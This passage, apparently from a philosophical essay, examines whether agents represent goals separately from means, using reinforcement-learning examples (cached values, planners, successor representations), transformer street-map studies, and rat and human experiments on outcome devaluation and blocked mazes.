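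Millikan's theory belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by its biological function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are double-sided, the core tenets of teleosemantics imply that all representations are. Human beliefs and desires would then be double-sided too, and none would be purely descriptive or purely directive. This would be a serious problem for Millikan's history of the mind, but a lesser one for the claim about obstacles, which only needs goal and means to be represented independently. A rat's representation of what the lever does could always incline it a little toward pressing, as long as that representation can change when the lever breaks without changing the goal of getting food.

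### The separation in symbols

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn from reward, offers a more exact way to state this distinction. Dung compares habitual control with model-free methods and goal-directed control with model-based ones.

A model-free system stores a cached value Q(s,a) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After acting, it receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s′*, and adjusts the stored value:

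Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the value, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new situation. The system stores only the adjusted value, not what the reward was or which situation followed.

A separated system stores two things. One is a reward function r_g(s′), which gives the worth of each situation when the system's goal is *g*. In the simplest case, this is 1 for the situation it seeks and 0 for all others. The other is a transition model P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to *s′*. From these it computes the values when it needs them:

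Q_g(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[r_g(s′) + γ max Q_g(s′,a′)]

The sum is over all situations that might follow. If the episode ends after one action, the γ term drops out, and the value is the sum of each outcome's probability times its worth.

Suppose the rat's lever delivers a pellet eight times in ten and its chain delivers water five times in ten. When the rat is hungry, a pellet is worth 10 to it and water is worth 1. When it is thirsty, these values are reversed. The experimenter may also swap the connections, so that the lever delivers water and the chain delivers pellets, with the same probabilities.

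| Goal | Connections | Value of lever | Value of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Original | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Water | Original | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Food | Swapped | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Water | Swapped | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

Goal and means are represented separately if *g* can change while P stays the same, and vice versa. A rat that becomes thirsty meets the first condition if it replaces r_food with r_water and keeps its model (first row to second). It meets the second if it learns the new connections and keeps r_food (first row to third). It can then combine r_water with the new model to get the values in the fourth row without further learning. Two reward functions and two models give four sets of values, and ten of each would give a hundred.

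A cached system that has learned only under the first row's conditions stores the numbers 8 and 0.5. It can't pass either half of the test, because neither the probability nor the worth can be recovered from their product. The 8 could have come from a pellet worth 10 that arrives eight times in ten, or from an outcome worth 8 that always arrives. Changing that number therefore can't change the goal alone or the means alone.

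A less obvious case is a system that caches separate action values for each goal, Q(s,a,g). A rat with this system would have one list of values for hunger and another for thirst, and it would turn from the lever to the chain as soon as it became thirsty. It seems to have replaced *g* and kept its knowledge of the lever, but it can do this only for goals under which it has already been rewarded. If the experimenter swaps what the lever and chain deliver, the rat has to relearn each list separately. With a transition model, it could correct the model once and compute both lists from it.

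### Goals that combine

Goals can combine with one another as well as with knowledge. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that goals are compositional control representations. Goals control behaviour by orienting it toward actions likely to achieve them, unlike desires, which may have no effect on behaviour, and habits, which may not be rational. They are compositional because they combine with other representations in ways systematically related to what the agent does. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and also wants to avoid injury will lengthen her practice runs gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will add it to her routine. Abel and Ho describe combining goals with knowledge about the world in this way as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

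They use a rat to show that combining goals differs from combining the behaviours that serve them. On one occasion the rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, so its best route bends to one side. On another it wants the big cheese and a small pink one on the other side. The rat would collect all three if it combined the goals first and then worked out a route, whereas averaging the two routes might take it straight to the big cheese and make it miss both small ones.

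Adding cached values can also fail. Suppose a left-hand tunnel leads to two doors, with 10 grams of blue cheese behind one and 10 grams of pink behind the other, and the rat has time to open only one. A right-hand tunnel leads to a dish with 6 grams of each. For a rat that wants only blue cheese, left is worth 10 and right 6, and the same is true for a rat that wants only pink. Adding these values gives 20 for left and 12 for right, but a rat that wants both kinds would get only 10 grams by going left and 12 by going right. The sum for left is too high because its two cached values depend on opening different doors, so the rat has to add the two reward functions and compute new values from its model.

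Abel and Ho borrow "syntax" and "semantics" from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is the form in which an agent represents it, such as a reward function. Its semantics is the preference this form expresses among ways of behaving. Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing. For example, doubling every number in r_water would not change the thirsty rat's choices.

A reward function can also fail to express a goal. Suppose the rat comes to two junctions in a row and its goal is to turn the same way at both. Each turn earns a reward that depends only on the junction and the direction. Left-left and right-right together contain the same four turns as left-right and right-left, so the two pairs earn the same total. The two routes that satisfy the goal therefore can't both earn more than the two that don't. Abel and Ho review work proving that, more generally, rewards of this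 kind can't express every preference among ways of behaving. A reward that also depended on the previous turn could express the rat's goal, and other notations, such as temporal logic, can express such goals directly. The r_g in the formula is one way to write down a goal, and an agent could write its goals another way and still keep them separate from its means.

### Separate without sentences

Shea and colleagues give reasons to doubt that syntax requires something like a language in an agent's head. By a concept they mean a reusable part of a thought, as a word is a reusable part of a sentence, and they show how a representation can do without such parts. In some restaurants, customers order by number. On the slip that reaches the kitchen, "142" means Sichuan beef with rice and "147" means beef in oyster sauce with noodles. Each number is a complete instruction, but no part of it stands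 for beef, so the chef can't read off the slip how many portions of beef he needs.

Representations with parts make it easier to apply what one has learned to new situations. Shea and colleagues imagine a person who searches under a particular oak when it is golden-brown and finds acorns. Because her thought has one part for the tree and another for its colour, she can extend the lesson to other golden-brown trees, and to the same tree once it is bare. An animal that represents the whole scene with one unstructured state learns only that searching in that scene yields acorns. It can still link the scene, the search and the acorns in its goal-directed system, and search there for as long as it wants acorns.

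Shea and colleagues hypothesise that rats may be like this, because rats apply what they have learned to new circumstances less readily than one would expect of animals with concepts. They warn that how widely an animal generalises can't settle the matter, since unstructured representations can also support generalisation if they stand for broad enough categories. But they do show that the hypothesis is coherent. The rat must use the same state to represent pellets in its knowledge of the lever and in its valuation of outcomes, but that state need not have parts. The claim about obstacles requires only a division between goal and means, and structure inside either one is an additional resource.

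### When one code carries both

The same cells in a brain, or units in an artificial network, may respond to both goals and means. If they do, it may seem wrong to say that the agent represents the two separately. Shea and colleagues review evidence that could be used for or against separate representation. The orbitofrontal cortex encodes the current values of outcomes, while in rats the prelimbic cortex and the dorsal caudate are involved in learning and encoding what actions lead to. But in humans the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex also seems to encode how effective actions are in getting reward.

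The objection confuses where representations are located with whether they can vary independently. Suppose two cells in the rat's brain carry both the value of pellets, *v*, and the strength of the link from lever to pellets, *c*. The first fires at a rate of *v* + *c* and the second at *v* + 2*c*. When *v* is 6 and *c* is 2, the rates are 8 and 10. If the rat eats its fill and *v* drops to 1, the rates become 3 and 5. Neither cell represents only the goal or only the means, and both rates have changed, but the difference between them is still *c*, which is 2. What the rat has learned about the lever is therefore intact, and other parts of the brain could recover it by subtracting the first rate from the second.

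Storing the two in different locations would not guarantee independence either. One region might store the value of pellets and another the link between the lever and pellets. If the regions were connected so that the link weakened whenever the value fell, a rat would forget what the lever does each time it ate its fill of pellets. Mixing the two does destroy independence if the brain keeps only the product of *v* and *c*, as a cached system in effect does, because it cannot then recover the two numbers.

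A scientist also has to change either *v* or *c* and observe whether the rat then acts on the new value together with the old link. Decoding both from the cells is not enough, because the rat might never use them separately. The result may be a matter of degree, if changing the goal disturbs the rat's knowledge a little without erasing it. Writers on AI similarly contrast clean and messy goal-directedness.

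Means can also depend on goals in a way that has nothing to do with shared cells, and this dependence is harder to dismiss. Abel and Ho discuss research on how people simplify their picture of the world to suit the task at hand. A driver planning a route across a familiar town leaves out the bicycle paths she knows, because cars can't use them. Her working model therefore depends on her goal, and it would be the wrong model if she decided to cycle instead. A hungry rat might similarly leave the water spout out of its model. It still passes the test if it keeps fuller knowledge of the cage, from which it can build a new working model when it becomes thirsty. If it had only learned about the parts of the cage that led to food, it would have a new goal when it became thirsty but no means representation to combine with it.

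## Why would keeping goal and means apart help when the usual route is blocked?

When a means fails, an agent that stores its goal separately from its means should have little to correct, whereas an agent that stores only the combined value of its actions has to correct the many values that depended on the failed means. A map of five places is small enough to show this difference move by move.

### Two routes to one goal

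An agent at S can reach G by the short route S–A–G or the long route S–B–C–G. It can travel each link in either direction. Entering G earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and other moves earn nothing. Each move before the rewarded one multiplies the reward by the discount factor, 0.9. The agent is greedy, so it always makes the move with the highest value.

Let Q(S,A) be the value of moving from S to A, and likewise for the other moves. After plenty of practice, Q(A,G) = 1 and, one move earlier, Q(S,A) = 0.9. Starting the long route has a lower value, Q(S,B) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going back from A to S also has a value of 0.81, because the best move from S has a value of 0.9. So the agent always takes the short route.

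Then somebody blocks the link between A and G. An agent that tries to cross it stays at A and gets no reward.

### Six failures with cached values

A model-free learner stores only these cached values. With a learning rate of 0.5, it moves the value of its latest action halfway toward the new estimate. A failed attempt brings no reward and leaves the learner at A, where the best value is at first Q(A,G). The new estimate is therefore 0.9 times the old value, so each failure lowers Q(A,G) by only 5 per cent.

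| Action | Q(A,G) | Q(A,S) | Q(S,A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks from S to A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Fails for the 1st time | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Fails for the 2nd time | 0.9025 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Fails for the 3rd time | 0.8574 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Fails for the 4th time | 0.8145 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Fails for the 5th time | 0.7738 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Walks back to S | 0.7738 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Walks to A again | 0.7738 | 0.81 | 0.8145 |
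| Walks back to S | 0.7738 | 0.7715 | 0.8145 |
| Walks to A a third time | 0.7738 | 0.7715 | 0.7555 |
| Fails for the 6th time | 0.7351 | 0.7715 | 0.7555 |
| Walks back to S | 0.7351 | 0.7503 | 0.7555 |

Q(S,A) is now below Q(S,B), which has stayed at 0.81, so the learner takes B. By then it has failed six times over three visits to A. It reaches G on its fifteenth action.

Part of the delay comes from the low learning rate. With a rate of 1, the learner would fail only two or three times, depending on how it broke a tie. But it would still go back to A a second time, because failing at A changes the value of trying the link, and Q(S,A) doesn't change until the learner next walks from S to A.

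### One failure with a model

A planner stores where each move leads and, separately, how much each place is worth under its present goal (the separation of P from r_g). When it fails at A, it deletes the link between A and G from its model and computes the values again, working backwards from the goal:

1. Moving from C to G is worth 1.
2. Moving from B to C is worth 0.9.
3. Moving from S to B is worth 0.81.
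4. Moving from A back to S is worth 0.729.
5. Moving from S to A is worth 0.6561.

Trying the link again would only waste a move, so the planner walks back to S, takes B and reaches G on its sixth action.

Both agents already had the right value for the long route, but the cached learner couldn't work out what a failure at A implied for a choice at S. This is clearer in a stricter test. Suppose an experimenter carries each agent straight to A, lets it discover the block, and then carries it back to S. The planner takes B. The cached learner still has Q(S,A) = 0.9 even after five failures, so it heads for A.

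In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated this test in a larger maze. They describe the difference between model-based and model-free agents as categorical. Once a model-based agent has learned about a change at one place, it can choose correctly at distant places without further practice, whereas a model-free agent must first travel from the test position to the place that changed. In their simulations, even a learner that could look one move ahead failed, because its stored values further back were out of date.

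### Moving the goal instead

A third kind of agent recovers at once from some changes but not others. It uses the successor representation, a stored prediction of how often the agent will visit each place in future if it keeps to its old policy, with later visits counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as

M(s,x) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = x)]

where the agent starts at *s*, the sum runs over *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the indicator 1(sₜ₊₁ = x) is 1 when the agent's next place is *x* and 0 otherwise. To value a place, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each *x* by the reward there and adds up the results. To compare moves, it can keep a separate row of expected visits for each one. On the two-route map, these are the rows for S before the block:

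| Move from S | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| To B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With a reward of 1 at G, the moves to A and B are worth 0.9 and 0.81, the same as the cached values. Now suppose the link stays open but the reward moves from G to C, while reaching G still ends a trip. Once the agent knows the reward has moved, the same rows give 0 for A and 0.9 for B, and it goes to B immediately. A cached-value learner goes to A and then to G, where it finds no reward. It reaches C only on its second trip, after visiting A three times.

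If the reward stays at G and the link breaks, the successor representation loses its advantage, because the row for moving to A still predicts 0.9 visits to G. If an experimenter carries the agent to A to discover the block and then back to S, the agent heads for A again. Without the experimenter, it may do no better than the cached learner. If it adjusts its predictions at the same rate of 0.5 and assumes that it will make the best move next, its values follow the cached learner's rule exactly, so it too fails six times before it takes B.

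*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains that this happens because the successor representation includes the consequences of actions but keeps rewards separate. According to *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019), people also adjust better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, though they can adjust to both to some extent.

The next table compares the three agents' first moves after each has learned of a change only at the places where it happened.

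| Change | Starting place | Cached values | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moves from G to C | S | Goes to A | Goes to B | Goes to B |
| Link A–G breaks | S | Goes to A | Goes to A | Goes to B |
| Reward moves from G to C | A | Goes to G | Has no preference | Goes back to S |

Moving the goal and blocking the means therefore test different abilities. An agent that adapts when the reward moves can apply a new goal to old knowledge, but it may still be unable to correct that knowledge when a route is blocked. Russek and colleagues point out that evidence for planning in animals and people has usually come from changes of reward, which an agent with a successor representation could often handle too.

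The last row of the table shows another limit. At A, the agent with the successor representation predicts no visits to C whichever way it goes, because its old policy leads from A to G and would bring it back to A if it returned to S. The agent represents the reward separately from its predictions, but those predictions still assume the old policy.

The successor representation keeps the goal apart from the means, since the rewards can change while the predictions stay the same. Yet an agent using it recovers slowly when a route is blocked, because each prediction sums up a whole series of moves. To switch routes quickly, an agent also needs knowledge of the individual links in a route, so that it can correct them one at a time and recombine them.

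Russek and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which have the agent store information about single moves. In the first, the agent learns where each move leads and recomputes its expected visits before each decision. It solves the blocked maze, but it still assumes it will follow its old policy, so it can overlook a larger reward in a part of the maze it has learned to avoid. In the second, the agent stores individual moves with their results and replays them between decisions, each time assuming it will make the best available move next. It matches a full planner after 10,000 replays, but with too few it can again adapt only to changes in reward.

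### One model for many goals

The planner's model also helps when the agent's destination changes. After reaching G, for example, the agent may want to go home to S. The shortest way back used to be through A. A planner that discovered the block on the way out will return through C and B. A cached-value learner has separate values for going home, which it hasn't corrected yet, so it will try to leave G through the blocked link.

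A model needs fewer stored numbers than cached values do, and the difference grows with the size of the map. The two-route map has five links, each of which can be travelled in both directions, so a model needs ten entries. Cached values for reaching every place would need eight numbers for each of the five goals, or forty in total, and the learner would have to experience reward at each goal to learn the values for that goal.

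The contrast is larger in a real city. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. A model of single moves on this map needs 9,846 entries, one per street. A table of expected visits from every intersection to every other has about 21 million entries, which hold for only one policy. Caching a value for every pairing of street and destination takes about 45 million entries.

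*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) reports that agents learned each of three simulated mazes once and then reused that knowledge for a series of goals, recomputing only their preferences when the goal changed. An agent that planned at both a coarse and a fine level reached all 16 goals. A version without the coarse level reached all five in the smallest maze, two of five in the medium one and none of six in the largest. Reuse thus depends on knowledge that remains informative over long distances. The walls stayed fixed in this experiment, so it doesn't show how either agent would cope with a new obstacle.

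In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that an agent's goal and its way of dividing up the world develop together, rather than the agent building a neutral model first and applying goals to it afterwards. In their framework, the goal determines which experiences the agent groups together. For example, someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route there as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't.

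This probably describes ordinary thinking better than a complete map does. But grouping routes by goal can cause trouble at an obstacle. An agent that represents S–A–G and S–B–C–G only as "ways to G" can't use the fact that one of them crosses a blocked link. Like the driver who leaves bicycle paths out of her working model, it needs fuller knowledge to fall back on. Amir and colleagues also assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and set aside how it acquires or updates one, so their theory doesn't explain how an agent should respond when the environment changes.

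### What planning costs

A cached-value learner can choose by comparing a few stored numbers, while a planner has to work out what would follow from each choice. With three possible moves at every point, a planner looking ahead ten moves has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to consider, and one looking ahead twenty has about 3.5 billion.

The planner can save work by combining sequences that arrive at the same place. On the two-route map, it then has to compute values for only a handful of places. Combining sequences helps much less when a situation consists of many independent facts. A building with 30 doors, each either open or shut, has more than a billion possible arrangements. Russek and colleagues report that it is widely believed the brain avoids some of this computation by relying partly on cached values.

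An agent can also make the search smaller. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, accept the usual contrast between fast, inflexible habits and slow, flexible goal-directed behaviour, but they let the two share skills. Their simulated robot first learns habits by trial and error. An internal variable of two numbers, which they call an intention, influences the network that controls its movements. To reach a goal, the robot searches for an intention whose predicted observations match that goal, and the same network then turns the intention into action. The robot can thus pursue goals without further training, and it searches over two numbers at a time instead of every detail of its movements. This presumably limits the robot at some obstacles, since the search can't find a means that the learned skills can't carry out.

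A planner's model can also be wrong. If it includes a link from B straight to G that does not exist, the planner will go to B, try the link, fail and correct the model. Discovering that a link has become available is harder. If the block between A and G disappears a week later, the planner will keep taking the long route, because its model gives it no reason to visit A. The greedy cached-value learner will do the same, since Q(S,A) is still below Q(S,B). To notice the change, either agent would have to check old obstacles from time to time, which takes extra moves whenever the obstacle is still there.

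Deleting a link after one failure is itself a risky policy. Suppose the obstacle is a sticking gate that opens on each attempt with probability *p*. For an agent already at A, continuing to try is worth

*p* / [1 − 0.9(1 − *p*)]

and going round is worth 0.729. It should keep trying whenever *p* is above about 0.21. If the gate opens half the time, for example, trying again is worth 0.91. A planner that gives up at once would do worse here than the stubborn cached learner. A better planner would store a probability for the link and revise it after each attempt. From S, where the long route is still worth 0.81, it should set out for A only if *p* is above about 0.47.

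Finally, a model helps only if it contains another route. If the agent has never been to B, deleting the link between A and G leaves its model with no route to the goal. Like the tenant without a key, it must explore to find a new means. A planner with a map of the U-shaped barrier could work out that it must first move away from the target, but without the map it might need wall-following or random movement like any other robot. An agent that wanders at random could find B before a planner that stops when its search fails.

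### Could broad training do the same job?

The comparison between the planner and the cached learner can seem unfair, since the learner practised on only one map, with every link open. If it had trained on many blocked maps and kept a record of which links had failed, it could cache one value for taking B when every link is open and another for when A–G has failed. After a single failure, it would look up the relevant values, walk back to S and take B without planning. A neural network trained on thousands of blocked mazes might do the same in mazes it had never seen.

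Seeing a trained agent take a detour successfully once does not show whether it computed the new route when the usual one was blocked or had learned it beforehand. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* gives the usual view that model-free learners need to relearn their policy when the workings of the environment change, but a learner may not need to if its training included that kind of change.

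However, the planner has an advantage when there are many possible obstacles. The five links on the small map can be open or blocked in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a learner could practise all of them. In Manhattan, there are 9,846 ways to close one street and more than 48 million ways to close two. A learner could not practise all of these, so it would have to generalise from the closures it had met.

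Testing agents on obstacles unlike those in training should therefore help distinguish the two kinds of agent. An experimenter could train an agent on mazes with one blocked link and test it on mazes with two. Or the experimenter could let the agent discover a block on the way to one goal, then give it another goal affected by the same block, in a combination that never occurred in training. A planner should pass both tests on the first try if its model contains the remaining routes. A policy that has only stored responses to familiar blocks should fail at least some of these tests. If a trained policy passed them all, it might have learned a model and a way of using it, even though nobody designed it to have either.

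The Manhattan research shows how hard such results are to interpret. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, a type of neural network, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides. Given a ride's origin, destination and turns so far, the networks predicted the next turn. They chose legal turns nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route, but their performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. A map reconstructed from their predictions contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learned the true street map.

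Broader training did not remove the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports results for a standard transformer trained on random rides through the city instead of shortest routes, so its training included many roundabout journeys. When random legal turns replaced three-quarters of the network's choices, 85 per cent of rides remained valid. An agent using the true map would have scored 100 per cent.

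Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a highly accurate map inside the network trained on random rides, even though the pattern just described looks like what one would expect from a policy without a map. From the activity that represented an intersection, they could recover exactly which turns were legal there in 99.4 per cent of cases. They also changed the network's internal record of the taxi's position to represent an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, they found at least one ride on which the network's next turn then led from that intersection to the destination. This indicates that the network can use the map to choose its turns.

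The network's failures had another cause, interference between its signals for different intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues made it take its lowest-probability legal turn three-quarters of the time, it made an illegal turn on 25.6 per cent of rides. A single forced turn disturbed its internal state no more than an ordinary one, but repeated forced turns left the taxi far from its destination after many moves, which had almost never happened in training. The signal for the taxi's current intersection then grew weak, signals for other intersections interfered with it, and the network chose turns that would have been legal somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, illegal turns became less likely.

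An agent can thus have a good map and still fail at an unfamiliar obstacle because it has lost track of where it is on that map. Success on obstacles very different from those in training is good evidence that an agent has a usable model, but failure is weak evidence that it lacks one.

The forced turns were also disturbances rather than blocked routes. They pushed the taxi off course but left every street open, so the network never had to correct its map. A test closer to the two-route example would close a street after training, let the network encounter the closure once, and then check whether it avoided that street on trips from other starting points to other destinations.

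## What do experiments on rats and people show?

Experimenters can change an agent's goal without changing its means, or the reverse. With rats, they have mostly changed the goal, by spoiling a food that the animals had learned to earn. Some older experiments blocked a familiar path instead. More recently, researchers have made both changes with the same people.

### Spoiling the food

The usual test for a habit, making its outcome worthless, is known as outcome devaluation. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, published an early and influential version with three stages:

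1. **Training.** Hungry rats press a lever to earn one food and also get a second food free.
2. **Devaluation.** The rats eat one of the foods and then become ill from an injection of lithium chloride, which gives them an aversion to it. For some rats this is the food they earned, and for the others it is the free food.
3. **Test.** The rats can press the lever again, but no food arrives.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the others. Both groups had felt ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. In a thesis that reviews this research, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, Nelson (2006) adds that the training was fairly short. The rats had earned 50 rewards for one press each, then 50 more for an average of nine presses each.

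The inference depends on testing the rats without reward, which psychologists call an extinction test. If each press still brought a pellet, a rat with an aversion would get something disgusting straight after pressing, and the cached value of pressing would fall with each pellet. The rat would soon press less even if it had no idea what the lever did. In an extinction test, pressing goes unrewarded in both groups, so cached values should fall at the same rate in both. The rats with the aversion learned in one stage that pressing brings a food and in another that the food makes them ill, but they have never become ill from a pellet they pressed for. If they press less than the other group, the best explanation is that they have combined the two facts.

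### What practice does

Adams published another set of experiments in 1982, which Nelson describes in detail. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, at one pellet per press. Adams then gave half of each group free pellets followed by lithium chloride. The other half, the controls, sat in the same chambers without pellets and received a harmless injection. He tested all the rats first without pellets and then with them.

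| Training before the pellets were spoiled | Test without pellets | Test with pellets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rewards | Pressed less than controls | Pressed less than controls |
| 500 rewards | Pressed about as much as controls | Pressed less than controls |

The last column shows that the heavily trained rats had learned to dislike the pellets, but this did not reduce their pressing until presses produced pellets again. Although the controls had never been ill, the 500-reward group's results indicate that illness alone did not make the 100-reward rats press less. If it had, it should have had the same effect after 500 rewards, and it did not.

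Pressing often was not enough to produce a habit. Adams made rats press about 500 times for only 100 pellets. Those trained over two days pressed less once the pellets were spoiled, but those trained over ten days did not. In another experiment, rats earned 100 pellets by pressing and got many more free while the levers were out of reach. They too kept pressing for spoiled pellets. Getting a lot of the food apparently helps to make a habit, even if the rat doesn't work for all of it.

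The rule for delivering rewards matters too. Under a ratio schedule, a rat gets food after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. Under an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that rats trained on ratio schedules pressed less once the food had been made unappealing, while rats trained on interval schedules did not. The difference remained when they matched the schedules on either the chance that a press would earn food or the time between rewards.

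Other researchers have trained rats for a long time without producing habits. Colwill and Rescorla taught rats two actions that earned the same food and a third that earned a different food. The rats practised one of the first two actions moderately and the other extensively. After the researchers devalued the shared food, the rats reduced both actions that earned it equally. Dickinson and his colleagues later suggested that rats with several actions and foods keep noticing how their actions affect what they get. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* likewise reports that rats pressing for alcohol on a ratio schedule were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

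Habits can also appear very early in training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever entered the cage at the start of each trial, and rats were sensitive to outcome devaluation after one session but rapidly lost that sensitivity with further training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the opposite order, with no devaluation effect after two or eight sessions but one after 16. So the amount of practice alone doesn't determine which form of control an animal uses.

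An animal can fail a devaluation test and still have its means representation. Nelson reviews experiments in which Killcross and Coutureau temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a part of the frontal lobe, in overtrained rats. The rats again pressed the lever less for a devalued food, so they must have kept their knowledge of what the lever did, although it had stopped controlling their pressing. A devaluation test therefore measures only the representations that are controlling behaviour at the time.

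### Why human habits are hard to produce

Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show in 2009 that practice turns people's actions into habits, as it did in Adams's rats. Their volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were full, and then had the chance to press again. Those who had trained for three days reduced their pressing for the snack they had eaten by less than those who had trained for one day.

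de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to get such an effect, and all five failed. Two of them were independent attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. The original had 31 participants in all, while de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group.

In one of the new tasks, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal when a square on the screen warned them of an electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group had two trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there. A student acting from habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that side. Longer training did not make such habitual responses more common in this task, in a similar task with loud noises, or in a task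 that measured slips of action.

These experiments show that the standard test doesn't easily detect in people the change that practice often produces in rats. They don't show that people have no habits. Nelson cites a diary study in which someone set off to get the car out, passed through the back porch, and put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. Thirty-three trials in one sitting is much less practice than most people have had with a light switch, and clear instructions may also help people stop an action that they would have continued if left to themselves.

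de Wit and colleagues draw attention to a further problem. A person may keep responding for an unwanted outcome either because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak, and the usual tests can't tell which. Their results fit the suggestion that people with compulsive disorders fail devaluation tests for the second reason. For the claim about obstacles, this means that a failed test may reflect a problem in combining goal and means rather than a lack of separate representations.

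### Changing what the action does

Contingency degradation tests the other half of the separation. The experimenter leaves the food as desirable as before but weakens the connection between the action and the food. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual measure of this connection, where *r* is the reward and *a* is the action:

ΔP = P(r | a) − P(r | not a)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in one of every 20 seconds in which it presses a lever, and never gets one otherwise. ΔP is then 0.05. If the experimenter also gives a free pellet in one of every 20 seconds without a press, ΔP drops to zero. A press is as likely to bring a pellet as before, but the rat no longer gains anything by pressing. On an omission schedule, where pressing prevents or delays food, ΔP is negative.

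Nelson describes an omission experiment that Dickinson and colleagues published in 1998. Rats learned to press two levers for pellets. Some earned 120 pellets on each lever and others earned 360. The experimenters then delivered sugar solution at random times, about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still earned pellets. The rats with less training pressed the delaying lever less than the other one, while the rats with more training pressed both at similar rates. A loss of appetite should have reduced pressing on both levers, so it can't explain the difference in the less-trained rats.

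Even so, the experiment is weaker evidence for a means representation than an extinction test is. The rats pressed the levers under the new arrangement, so they could learn from its effects. If pressing one lever kept leading to a longer wait for sugar, that lever's cached value would also fall, though perhaps slowly. It would be better to let the rats learn about the changed connection in one place and then test them elsewhere without reward.

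Liljeholm argues that the usual theories of goal-directed choice mix up what actions do with how much their outcomes are worth. Suppose a rat is equally hungry and thirsty. In one pair of levers, the left always delivers food and the right always delivers water. In another pair, each lever delivers food half the time and water half the time. All four levers have the same value, but only the first pair lets the rat choose water when it becomes thirstier. Liljeholm's measure, instrumental divergence, is how much the outcome probabilities of the available actions differ, regardless of what the outcomes are worth. It is 1 bit for the first pair and 0 for the second.

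People seem to care about this difference. In an experiment by Norton and Liljeholm, a model that treated divergence as a kind of reward predicted people's choices between gambling rooms better than models that counted only money. This suggests that people represent what their actions can do partly separately from what they want at the moment. The experiment doesn't show how they would respond if one of those actions stopped working.

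### Tolman and Honzik's maze

Researchers tested rats with blocked routes long before the devaluation test existed. The psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik described the best-known example in a 1930 paper on "insight" in rats. Their maze had three paths from a choice point to food. Path 1 was the shortest. Path 2 was longer and joined path 1 before the food, so they shared the final stretch. Path 3 was the longest and reached the food without using that stretch. After training, the rats preferred shorter paths to longer ones.

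When Tolman and Honzik put a block early on path 1, the rats went back and took path 2, the next shortest. In the critical test, they put the block in the stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared. Rats that ran up path 1, met this block and returned to the choice point mostly took path 3 without first trying path 2. Tolman and Honzik took this as evidence that the rats had grasped the layout and understood that the block closed both shorter paths.

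To see why this choice is interesting, suppose path 1 takes two moves, path 2 takes three and path 3 takes four, with the same discount factor of 0.9 as in the earlier two-route example. The table gives the value of starting along each path before the block, and then for two agents that have just met the block for the first time and returned to the choice point.

| Path | Before the block | Planner after the block | Cached-value learner after the block |
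|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

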